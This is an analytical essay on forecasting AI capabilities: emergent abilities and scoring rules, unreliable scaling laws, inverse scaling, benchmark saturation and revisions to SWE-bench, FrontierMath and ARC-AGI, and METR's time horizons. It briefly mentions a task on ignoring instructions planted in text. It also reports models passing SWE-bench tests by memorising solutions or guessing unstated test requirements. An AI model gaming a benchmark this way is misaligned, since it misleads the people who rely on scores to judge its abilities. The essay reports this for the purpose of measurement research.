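Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the objection into a mathematical model. Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose the average loss per token, ℓ, falls smoothly with the number of parameters N:

ℓ(N) = (N/c)^α, with c > 0 and α < 0.

The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability p that the model gives to the correct token, so p = e^(−ℓ). If an answer has L tokens, all of them must be right, and mistakes are independent of one another, then

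exact match = p^L = e^(−Lℓ).

A rule with partial credit could instead count the wrong tokens, which number L(1 − p) on average. For an answer of 30 tokens, the two rules give very different pictures of the same models:

| Probability that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 3.0 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 74% |

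Raising token accuracy from 0.80 to 0.90 removes three mistakes per answer and adds about four points of exact match, while raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 removes just over one mistake and adds over 50 points. Exact match rises by about 0.05 points per percentage point of token accuracy at p = 0.80, and by about 22 points at p = 0.99.

A small test makes the early part of the curve look even flatter. With 100 questions, the model at 0.80 has an 88% chance of getting none of them right. With 10,000 questions, it would get about 12 right, and an analyst could see that its ability wasn't zero.

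The formula also implies that the apparent threshold depends on the length of the answer. Exact match depends only on L times ℓ, so if the loss halves each time a model becomes ten times larger, an answer twice as long needs a model ten times larger to reach the same score. A test designer could therefore raise the model size at which an ability seems to emerge by a factor of ten by asking for answers twice as long.

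### Rescoring GPT-3, BIG-bench and vision models

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact match, scores on answers of four or five digits jumped at the largest size. When the same outputs were scored by the number of edits needed to correct them, performance improved steadily with size. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance under exact match. The models' exact-match scores also fell with answer length roughly as p^L predicts, although mistakes in real answers are not independent.

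For BIG-bench, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" relied mostly on published scores. It used an index that is high when the score changes much more between two successive model sizes than it typically does, and found possible jumps under at most 5 of the suite's 39 scoring rules. Two rules accounted for more than 92% of the jumps that Jason Wei had labelled by hand: exact match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise.

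The 92% is the share of jumps that appeared under those two rules. It does not mean that 92% of jumps vanished on rescoring, and it would be unremarkable if the two rules had also produced most of BIG-bench's scores. More direct evidence comes from LaMDA, whose outputs were public. Its jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared gaps between a model's probabilities and the right answer (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others), so lower is better.

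Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps deliberately. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the photographs whose error was below a cutoff, some cutoffs produced a jump. With networks that classify handwritten characters, they produced a jump by giving credit only if every image in a sequence was classified correctly. A scoring rule is therefore enough to create a jump. This doesn't show that scoring created all the jumps in language models, and Schaeffer and colleagues state that they are not claiming language models cannot have emergent abilities.

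"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also raises a selection problem. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about 10 model families, or about 88,000 combinations (the paper says roughly a million). With that many combinations, a few curves will look like jumps by chance.

### When only a complete answer is useful

A command that deletes the wrong file because of one mistaken character is useless, even if the rest is correct. For someone who needs 30 correct tokens in a row, the rise from 21% to 74% is a real change, and the average number of wrong tokens is misleading. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on what people want. Their argument counters the claim that something abrupt must have happened inside the model, but not the claim that the model's usefulness rose abruptly.

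Forecasters also can't always calculate a sharp score, such as exact match, from a smooth one, such as average token accuracy. An average token accuracy of 0.80 gives 0.1% exact match only if mistakes occur independently. At the same average, exact match is 80% if all the mistakes fall in a fifth of the answers, and zero if every answer contains exactly six mistakes. To predict exact match, a forecaster needs to know how mistakes cluster and whether the clustering changes as models grow.

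### A threshold in the loss

Some abilities still show thresholds under smooth scores. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mix of English and Chinese text and compared their test scores with their pretraining loss. Models with equal loss scored about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb.

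Du and colleagues rescored two of those four, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, with the probability of the correct option and with the Brier score, and still found the threshold. Before the threshold, the Brier score improved only towards that of an ignorant guesser. Giving each of four options a probability of 25% scores (3/4)² + 3 × (1/4)² = 0.75, and no model did better than that until its loss passed the threshold. A model can approach 0.75 from above by becoming less confident in wrong answers, so a smooth Brier curve doesn't prove that the model is gradually learning the subject. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that whether emergence is a mirage depends on what a score means for mastery of the task as well as on the score's mathematical form.

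This evidence supports a narrower kind of emergence than the 2022 charts suggested. Scores rise gradually after the threshold, so the surprise is a change in slope rather than a sudden jump. The four tests are also less independent than they look, since two are exam collections and the other two are the same mathematics problems in English and Chinese. The loss threshold of 2.2 does not carry over to other models, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developers split it into tokens. Still, a forecaster with only the models above 2.2 would have seen no sign in any of the three scores that MMLU was about to improve.

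### Probability on the wrong options

Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) described smooth scores as continuous and predictable, as if the two went together. Schaeffer's next paper on the subject, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), distinguishes the two. It follows multiple-choice scores through each step of their calculation for five model families and twelve benchmarks.

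The calculation starts with the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write. It then converts this to a probability, rescales it so that the probabilities of the listed options add up to 100%, and checks whether the correct option has the highest probability. For each question, the researchers measured how closely the result at each step tracked training compute. On a benchmark of hard science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions at the first step, but for only 40% after the rescaling. The final check lowered the correlations further.

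The correlation is lost because the score depends on how the model divides probability among the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option 40% on a question with four options. It answers correctly if the other three get 20% each, but wrongly if one of them gets the remaining 60%. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting how the model will divide probability among the wrong options on each question, and changes in that division don't cancel out when scores are averaged. The Brier score also depends on the wrong options, so using it does not restore the correlation.

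Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities models assign to right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases, so it might be possible to forecast each option's probability separately. But for a given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and the paper leaves open whether such forecasts would work.

### One training run per size

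Most scaling charts show a single training run for each model size. The result of a run depends partly on chance, because a random *seed* sets the network's starting weights and the order of its training data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks to add numbers, using 200 seeds at each size, and tested them on longer numbers than they were trained on.

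At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, those that had learned to handle longer numbers and those that had not. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose fairly gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A chart with one run per size could show a jump or a smooth rise, depending on the seed. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the worst loss on any token of the answer. On this account, the jump in a single model is real, but the chance of getting a successful model changes smoothly with size.

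Training large language models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues instead took a small Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, scrambled its last layers in 80 different ways, and trained each copy further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. With MMLU at 10% of the mixture, some copies scored near zero and others 25% or more. Copies of a model three times larger all scored roughly 25% or better. Guessing scores 25%, so much of this difference is between models that had learned the modest skill of replying with a valid option and models that had not. It is unknown whether complete training runs of the largest models also split into groups.

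One abrupt change remained after the averaging. No addition network below a minimum size succeeded, and the successful group appeared suddenly just above it. That minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a forecaster who watched single runs would have placed the minimum far too high.

### How often loss predicts test scores

Many researchers hope to forecast test scores from pretraining loss, which follows fairly regular *scaling laws*. They usually fit a curve such as

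y = a·e^(cx) + b,

where y is the test score, x measures how badly the model predicts some held-out text, and a, b and c are constants. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to an earlier study of 46 tests and found that only 18 of them, or 39%, followed such a curve closely. On the others, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, fluctuated, showed no trend or broke through suddenly.

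The choice of held-out text can reverse a comparison. At a given loss on ordinary web text, models trained on the RedPajama dataset did better on a conversational question test than models trained on the C4 dataset. But the C4 models did better at a given loss on computer code, even though the models and their answers were the same.

Details of the test also affect the trend. On a test of common sense, one research group found that scores changed direction as models improved, while another found that they followed a clean curve. The groups used different model designs and prompts, and one offered fewer answer choices. On another test, the second group found no trend, but its models covered only a narrow range of losses. The trend was clearer across the first group's wider range.

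That last case is one reason not to treat 39% as the general success rate of downstream forecasts, since some of the failures may come from looking at too narrow a range. Another is that all the data come from two projects. Lourie and colleagues think better methods might make the fits more reliable. Reporting would have to improve first. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed over 50 papers on scaling and found that most left out details needed to reproduce their curves.

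### Falling scores that turned upward

A forecaster who extends a flat performance trend will miss an emergent ability, and extending a falling trend can be just as misleading. The Inverse Scaling Prize offered money for tasks on which larger language models do worse, and *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) describes the 11 winners among 99 submissions. In one, the model has to write a phrase that begins like a famous quotation but ends differently, and larger models tend to finish the quotation instead. In another, the prompt redefines a familiar symbol, for example by setting π to 462, and larger models are more likely to use the old meaning.

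The organisers guarded against two easy ways to manufacture such a trend. They hired people to check the answers, because scores on a true-or-false test with swapped labels would almost certainly fall with scale, much as the flix rate would. They also ran the tasks on private models that the contestants had not seen.

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which has the same lead author as the emergence paper, then tested PaLM on the 11 tasks. PaLM was trained with about five times the compute of any model in the contest. Scores still fell with scale on only four tasks. On six they fell and then rose, and on one they rose throughout. With one worked example in the prompt, the four tasks with falling scores became flat or U-shaped.

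The reversal should not have been very surprising, because contestants had searched for tasks on which scores fell as the models then available got larger. The private models guarded against quirks of one model family, but they covered a similar range of sizes, so they couldn't show whether scores would keep falling in still larger models. In terms of the five tests, the organisers had resampled the models but hadn't tested new cases at a larger scale.

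Wei and colleagues speculate that each task contains an easier distractor task, such as answering a question as if the word "not" were missing. In their explanation, small models guess, medium-sized models do the distractor task instead, and large ones may learn to ignore it. They did not test this directly, and the evidence for the upturn comes from only four sizes of PaLM. On several tasks the largest model still did no better than the smallest, so a task with a U-shaped curve is not necessarily solved.

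Performance can also improve with scale and then decline, as it did on a task about ignoring instructions planted in a text. Some reversals may come from averaging over seeds. In one of Zhao and colleagues' counting experiments, successful runs kept improving as networks grew, but fewer runs succeeded, so the average score dipped. Researchers can still find falling trends when they look for them. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks designed so that accuracy falls as models reason for longer. These tasks show that a failure exists, but they can't show how common failures like it are, because they were chosen to produce them.

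### Which claim projects

Smooth quantities have the best forecasting record. Within a model family, the probability assigned to the correct answer, before any comparison with the wrong options, tracks compute closely on most questions. A forecaster can reasonably extend that relationship some way beyond the largest model tested if the training data and methods stay similar. However, the result is a forecast of probabilities, which few people can use.

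A sharp score on its own is a much weaker basis for forecasting. While it is at chance level, it supports no forecast in either direction, as the PaLM result on word meanings showed. Once it rises above chance, it may follow a regular curve for a while, but the 30-token table shows how quickly its slope can change even when the underlying progress is steady.

Most forecasts that matter therefore depend on the mapping from the smooth quantity to the sharp one, and that mapping needs its own evidence. The analyst has to measure how mistakes cluster in long answers instead of assuming they are independent, and track the probability the model gives to the wrong options in multiple-choice tests. Forecasting from pretraining loss requires keeping the held-out text and prompt format fixed, fitting the curve on the specific test, and then checking it on models larger than those used in the fit. A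 jump in the sharp score can be predictable if the mapping passes such a check. Until someone has checked it, a smooth loss curve gives no more reason than a run of zero scores to expect a dangerous ability to stay absent.

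## Saturated, revised and replaced benchmarks

The dispute over emergent abilities was about scores near zero. Forecasters have a different problem near the maximum, where scores must rise more slowly even if the models keep improving at the same rate. Test-makers then correct the test or replace it with a harder one, often under the same name, so a line through the results can join scores that mean different things.

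### Why a bounded score must bend

Suppose the best score on a test was 50% two years ago, 73% last year and 88% this year. The latest gain was 15 points, and another 15 would give an impossible 103%. To extend the series, a forecaster needs a scale without a top. The usual choice is the *logit*, the natural logarithm of the odds that an answer is right:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A model that scores 50% gets one item right for each one it gets wrong, so its odds are 1 and its logit is 0. At 73% the odds are about 2.7 and the logit is 1. At 88% the odds are about 7.3 and the logit is 2. The three scores are therefore equally spaced on the logit scale, and the next step gives 95%.

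Steady progress on the logit scale looks like an S-curve on a chart of percentages. A gain of 0.1 logits raises a score of 50% by 2.5 points, but a score of 95% by only about half a point. Flattening scores near the top of a test therefore don't, on their own, show that AI progress is slowing.

Using the logit rules out impossible forecasts, but the forecasts can still be wrong. Scores may stall if the last few items on a test are far harder than the rest, or models may soon solve them all if they are no harder. The scale also magnifies the effect of luck near the top. On a test with 41 problems, one more correct answer adds about 0.1 to the logit of a model that solves half of them. Going from 39 correct to 40 adds about 0.7, and a perfect score has no finite logit.

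A model with a perfect score could be slightly better than the test requires or vastly better. This matters for safety because developers have used low scores as evidence that their models lack dangerous abilities. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) argues that by early 2026 it was becoming hard to find tests that could still set an upper limit on a model's abilities.

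### Mistakes in the answer key

The highest achievable score is often below 100%, because a correct answer is marked wrong if the answer key is wrong. If that maximum is c, the forecaster should replace 1 − p in the logit with c − p. As the score p approaches c, small errors in c change the logit a lot.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real issues from open-source software projects, each with automatic tests that check a model's solution. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. To find out whether the models or the test caused the slowdown, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 59.4% of the audited problems had faults that made them extremely difficult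 or impossible to solve. Some tests, for example, required a function name that the problem description never mentioned.

That is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the whole test. If no model can solve any of them, the maximum score is 83.6%. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% is then 1.25 on the corrected logit scale, compared with 0.35 if the maximum is 100%, so how fast progress appears depends on the assumed maximum.

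Faulty items also flatten a trend well before scores reach the maximum. If 16.4% of items are unsolvable and spread evenly over the test, a model that would otherwise score 20% loses about 3 points, while one that would otherwise score 95% loses about 16.

### Choosing items that models fail

Test-makers look for items that current models fail, to keep a new test from saturating immediately. This guarantees a low first score and exaggerates the later rise.

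Suppose a test-maker has 1,000 candidate items. The best current model has a 90% chance of solving each item in one half and a 10% chance of solving each item in the other. The test-maker runs the model once and keeps the items it fails, which on average are 50 of the easier ones and 450 of the harder ones. The model's score on the new test is zero by construction. But on a second run, the same model should solve 45 items of each sort, or 18% of the test.

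Now suppose the next model solves 95% of the easier items and 40% of the harder ones. The score rises from 50% to 67.5% on the original 1,000 items, and from zero to 45.5% on the new test. If the old model were run on the new test a second time and that score reported instead, it would start at 18% rather than zero. The rise would then be 27.5 points, still more than the 17.5 points on the original items.

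Selection of this kind can be sensible. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests AI systems on 68 mathematical conjectures from a collection associated with Paul Erdős. Bloom chose them for interest and difficulty from 652 problems that were still open in August 2026. AI systems had already solved several previously open problems, which were therefore ineligible. GPT-6 Astra, the best of five systems, solved two problems (3%) with a budget of $300 for each problem.

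A later score of 30% would be a real mathematical achievement, but the 3% is of little use in predicting when to expect it. The highest achievable score is also unknown, because nobody knows which of the problems today's mathematics can settle. The systems have to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, so there is no answer key that could contain errors. But Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* warns that some problems may have been translated into Lean incorrectly.

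### Training towards the test

Once a test becomes well known, developers have a reason to raise their scores on it. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less reliable when people make it a target. Like the fix rate, a score that developers train towards becomes a worse guide to other work, even if the models get better at the kind of problem it tests.

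Test items and their answers can also end up in the training data, which researchers call *contamination*. Suppose a model has memorised a share k of the items and solves a share a of the rest. Its score is

s = k + (1 − k)a.

If a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's problems without having seen them, and it then memorizes the answers to a random 40% of the problems, its score rises from 60% to 76% without any gain in ability. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) attributes saturation both to better models and to the likely presence of many test sets in training data. The scores alone can't show how much each contributes, so a forecaster needs other evidence, such as results on problems the developer has never had access to.

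### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is a collection of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, almost all unpublished, that Epoch AI built with funding from OpenAI. At its release, Epoch AI reported that models could solve less than 2% of the problems. Epoch AI added the hardest part, Tier 4, in July 2025. It has 50 research-level problems, two of which are public, and Epoch AI scored models on the other 48. The best Tier 4 score rose from about 6% to almost 98% in fourteen months, but Epoch AI revised the test during that time.

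| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Problems solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1 | 3 of 48 | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 1 | 6 of 48 | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1 | 18 of 48 | 38% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 2 | 24 of 41 | 58.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 40 of 41 | 97.6% |

AI World reported o4-mini's score. Epoch AI announced the two later records on version 1 in *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The Aggregate Digest (2026) listed GPT-5.4 Pro's score on version 2. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the final score to 98%.

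According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the 12 June 2026 version addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed seven. The same model, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 21 points higher on the new version. Removing the seven problems could have raised its score from 38% to at most 44%, if it had failed all of them. Most of the remaining gain presumably came from the corrected problems, though luck and different test settings can also change scores between runs.

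About 21 of the 91 points between o4-mini and Astra therefore came from repairing the test. The repair made the later scores more accurate, so the misleading scores on the chart are the earlier ones, which were too low.

On the easier Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro went from 50% to 82%. This undermines an estimate in Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025). In October 2025, models had between them solved 57% of those problems at least once, and Epoch AI estimated that unlimited further attempts would raise this to at most 70%. It assumed that another 10% of the problems were faulty, which seemed cautious because its original estimate was 7% and it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%. That left 20% of the problems as sound but probably out of reach. By May 2026, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems,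 according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Many of the problems that had seemed too hard for the models were therefore probably faulty.

The October article also repeated a projection that the best score on Tiers 1–3 would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. GPT-5.4 Pro set a record of 50% on version 1 and scored well above 70% on version 2 before the end of June. Whether the projection came true therefore depends on which version of FrontierMath is used.

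The prediction market question *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, on Manifold, has this ambiguity in its rules. It asks for the highest score by the end of 2026, and uses the updated test if Epoch AI releases one of comparable difficulty. In May 2026, traders put the probability of a score of 90% or more at about 4%. Their predicate was "score on the old problems until a revision, and on the revised problems afterwards". Even a trader who knew exactly how the old scores would develop still had to guess how a revision would affect the score.

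Epoch AI had made smaller changes before. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, in November 2025 it let models write ten times as much before answering, because more of them were hitting the limit, and reran only a selection of recent, strong models. GPT-5 had gained about four points on Tiers 1–3 from a tenfold increase. In January 2026 Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems. It could regrade old answers to one, and for the other it reran every model that had scored over 10%, two of which solved the corrected problem. Rerunning only some models was reasonable, but it left some older, weaker models with scores from slightly different conditions.

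Contamination is less likely to explain the rise than it would be for a public test, though OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI withheld. On Tiers 1–3, it did better on the problems OpenAI could access, 52% to 42%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and these results are for GPT-5.4 Pro, not Astra.

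### SWE-bench Verified and its successor

SWE-bench started in 2023 with problems from 12 Python projects. OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of them and published the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. OpenAI later audited problems that a model often failed, so the audit was well suited to finding tests that were too strict, but not tests that were too lenient.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) checked instead whether the tests were too lenient. METR hired four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written solutions to 95 problems. Most of the solutions had passed the tests. They came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

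Maintainers can disagree about whether code is good enough, so METR also gave them 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with an acceptance rate of 34% scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. On average, the adjusted score was 24 points lower than the automatic one. Some of the rejected solutions broke other code or didn't fix the original problem, while others worked but didn't meet the project's style standards.

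The gap appeared in all three projects, but there is much less evidence that it is growing. The maintainers' score rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic one, with a standard error of 5.5. Including only models that were the best available at release reduced that difference to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one project, scikit-learn, the maintainers' score rose faster than the automatic one. The study supports discounting SWE-bench scores from that period, but not projecting a widening gap. METR also notes that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work, so the gap isn't a fixed limit on what the models can do.

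METR assumed that the maintainers would reject any solution that failed the tests. To check this, it had them review 31 failed solutions to 27 problems, and they found a valid solution to only one problem. A test that could reject a good solution affects a model's score only if the model writes such a solution, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the 82 faulty problems OpenAI reported. METR's check was also small, covering three of the twelve projects.

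The problems and their solutions are public, which makes contamination hard to avoid. OpenAI first suspected it when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the problem description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three reproduced the original solution or exact details of the description for some problems.

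OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the test, and it stopped reporting them. The evidence clearly shows exposure, but not how many points it added. A later score gives a rough idea. Live in the Future, a blog, reported that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.6%, or 438 of the 500 problems. OpenAI had found 82 of the 500 faulty, which leaves 418, so Opus 4.7 must have passed at least 20 of the faulty ones by guessing or remembering what the tests required.

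OpenAI recommended a harder test, SWE-bench Pro, with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. The Center for AI Safety also switched its public dashboard to this test, as it announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this test too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

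The engineers in that audit marked 249 tasks as broken, which leaves 482 sound ones. A score of 80.3% means 587 passes, so at least 105 were on broken tasks. Some of those tasks had lenient tests that accepted incomplete work. The engineers named lenient tests as the most common fault for 9.4% of the tasks, about 69, so this fault can't account for all 105 passes. The 57-point rise is therefore a mixture of better programming, lenient marking and successful guesses about unstated requirements. Extrapolating it as a trend in programming ability alone would be a mistake.

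### ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is a series of tests from the organisation ARC Prize. The first two versions used static puzzles, in which a model has to work out a rule from a few examples. ARC-AGI-3, which the software developer Simon Willison dates to March 2026, puts the model into unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to discover the goal and the rules by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

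"The best score on the current version of ARC-AGI" measures performance on static puzzles until March 2026 and on games afterwards. Few real measures are closer to grue. Someone who projected it past that date in 2025 was predicting scores on games that did not exist yet.

Goodman's date was arbitrary, whereas the date here depends on the models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the tests have to advance along with AI. If ARC Prize releases a harder version whenever models do well, progress lowers the score on the current version. AI will then keep doing badly on the newest version and catching up on older ones, so the trend people see will depend on which versions they follow. Both patterns may well continue, but they depend on ARC Prize's decisions as well as on the models.

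The score on ARC-AGI-3 also depends heavily on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of this low score to the official harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long records instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

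ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra with both kinds of harness. Its best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own memory features. ARC Prize defends the standard harness on the grounds that it treats every company's models alike and that a truly general intelligence should cope with it. OpenAI argues that its own settings match how people use its products. The standard harness is better for comparing companies, while OpenAI's settings are better for estimating what a customer can get done.

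Using the same harness throughout matters most when measuring a trend. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% with Astra. A chart that instead followed Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, from a different harness, would add 37 points that came from the harness. It would also make the test look saturated, when models on the standard harness still fall short of a perfect score by more than a third of the scale. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with separate labels.

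### Joining old tests to new ones

An analyst who wants one long series has to join the tests. METR had to do this when it added longer tasks to its suite, and Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* joins many tests at once statistically. There are three main methods for joining just two tests, and each preserves something different.

The cheapest is to use a model that has taken both. Claude Opus 4.7, according to Live in the Future, scored 87.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 64.3% on Pro. The analyst can treat this gap as a difference in points, a ratio or a difference in logits, and use it to convert the first and latest records on Pro into scores on Verified:

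| Conversion from Pro to Verified | First record, 23.3% | Latest record, 80.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Add 23.3 points | 46.6% | 103.6% |
| Multiply by 1.36 | 31.7% | 109.4% |
| Add 1.37 logits | 54.4% | 94.1% |

Only the logit conversion gives possible scores, and even its 94.1% doesn't account for the faulty problems on Verified. All three conversions preserve the order of the models within each test. They preserve the distances between models only if the gap between the tests is the same for every model, which an analyst can't check with only one model scored on both tests. For example, a model that is unusually good at Python would have a larger gap than others, since Pro includes other languages. With several models scored on both tests, the analyst could at least see how much the gap varies.

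Running the old models on the new test removes the need to convert scores. It best preserves what the score means, because every point on the chart comes from the same problems and marking. Epoch AI did this for a selection of notable models after revising FrontierMath. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcements, reports that scores rose across the board but rankings stayed broadly similar. Forecasts of which model would lead were therefore safer than forecasts of a particular score.

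Rerunning older models is expensive, though, and impossible once a company has withdrawn them. It also works badly if the new test is much harder. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3, so weaker models would all score close to zero, and the chart would not show the years of progress between them.

The third method comes from price statistics. Shops keep changing what they sell, so statisticians measure the price rise over each short period using only goods sold at both the start and the end, then multiply the rises together. An analyst can do the equivalent for AI tests by adding the logit gains measured within each version. On version 1 of FrontierMath Tier 4, the gain from GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.4 Pro was 1.4. On version 2, the gain from GPT-5.4 Pro to Astra was 3.3. The chained total, calculated from the unrounded gains, is about 4.8, compared with 5.6 when the revision is ignored.

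Chaining preserves the progress from one model to the next, but the total is no longer the share of problems solved in any particular set. Errors also build up from link to link. If Astra had solved one problem fewer, the total would have been 0.7 lower. If test-makers fill each new test with items that current models fail, each link exaggerates the next model's gain, and the chain adds up these exaggerations.

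All three methods work only if the two tests measure roughly the same thing, as the two versions of FrontierMath do. Such pairs are becoming less common. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that designers can no longer make a lasting test from text-only tasks that are quick, easy to grade and better suited to human experts than to AI, and must give up at least one of those features. When games replace static puzzles, for example, a model's gain on the puzzles is a poor guide to its gain on the games, and an analyst does better to plot the two separately than to look for a conversion factor.

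## METR's time horizon and the choice of tasks

METR designed its time horizon partly to avoid needing a conversion factor to join one test to another when the first saturates. It measures every task by how long it takes a human, so a three-second question and an eight-hour project can belong to the same series. But the trend still depends on which tasks METR includes and how accurately it estimates the time they take.

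### From working times to a doubling time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts with 170 tasks that a program can score. The shortest 66 are single steps, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, which takes a person about three seconds. Most of the others take between a minute and 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to fix the input files for a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to achieve a 30-fold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies.

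METR timed professional programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists on most of the tasks, in more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves.

Each AI model then tries each task about eight times. Every attempt counts as a pass or a fail, and the researchers fit a curve to each model's results:

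p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p is the predicted chance of success on a task of length t, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. If h is one hour and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a four-hour one.

The same curve gives an 80% horizon, h/4^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but doubled about as fast. The similar doubling times are weaker evidence than they look, because both horizons come from one curve with only two adjustable parameters.

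Finally, the researchers plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. Horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. The slope corresponds to a doubling every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

Kwa and colleagues trusted this slope more than any single horizon. Tasks that take people the same amount of time vary widely in difficulty for AI, so a suite that happened to contain tasks that are easy for AI would lengthen every model's horizon. If it lengthened them all by the same factor, the line would move up without getting steeper. A revision of the suite in January 2026 tested that reasoning.

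### New tasks, same models

For the new version, Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, which left 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, including these:

| Model | Horizon on old tasks (minutes) | Horizon on new tasks (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
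| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

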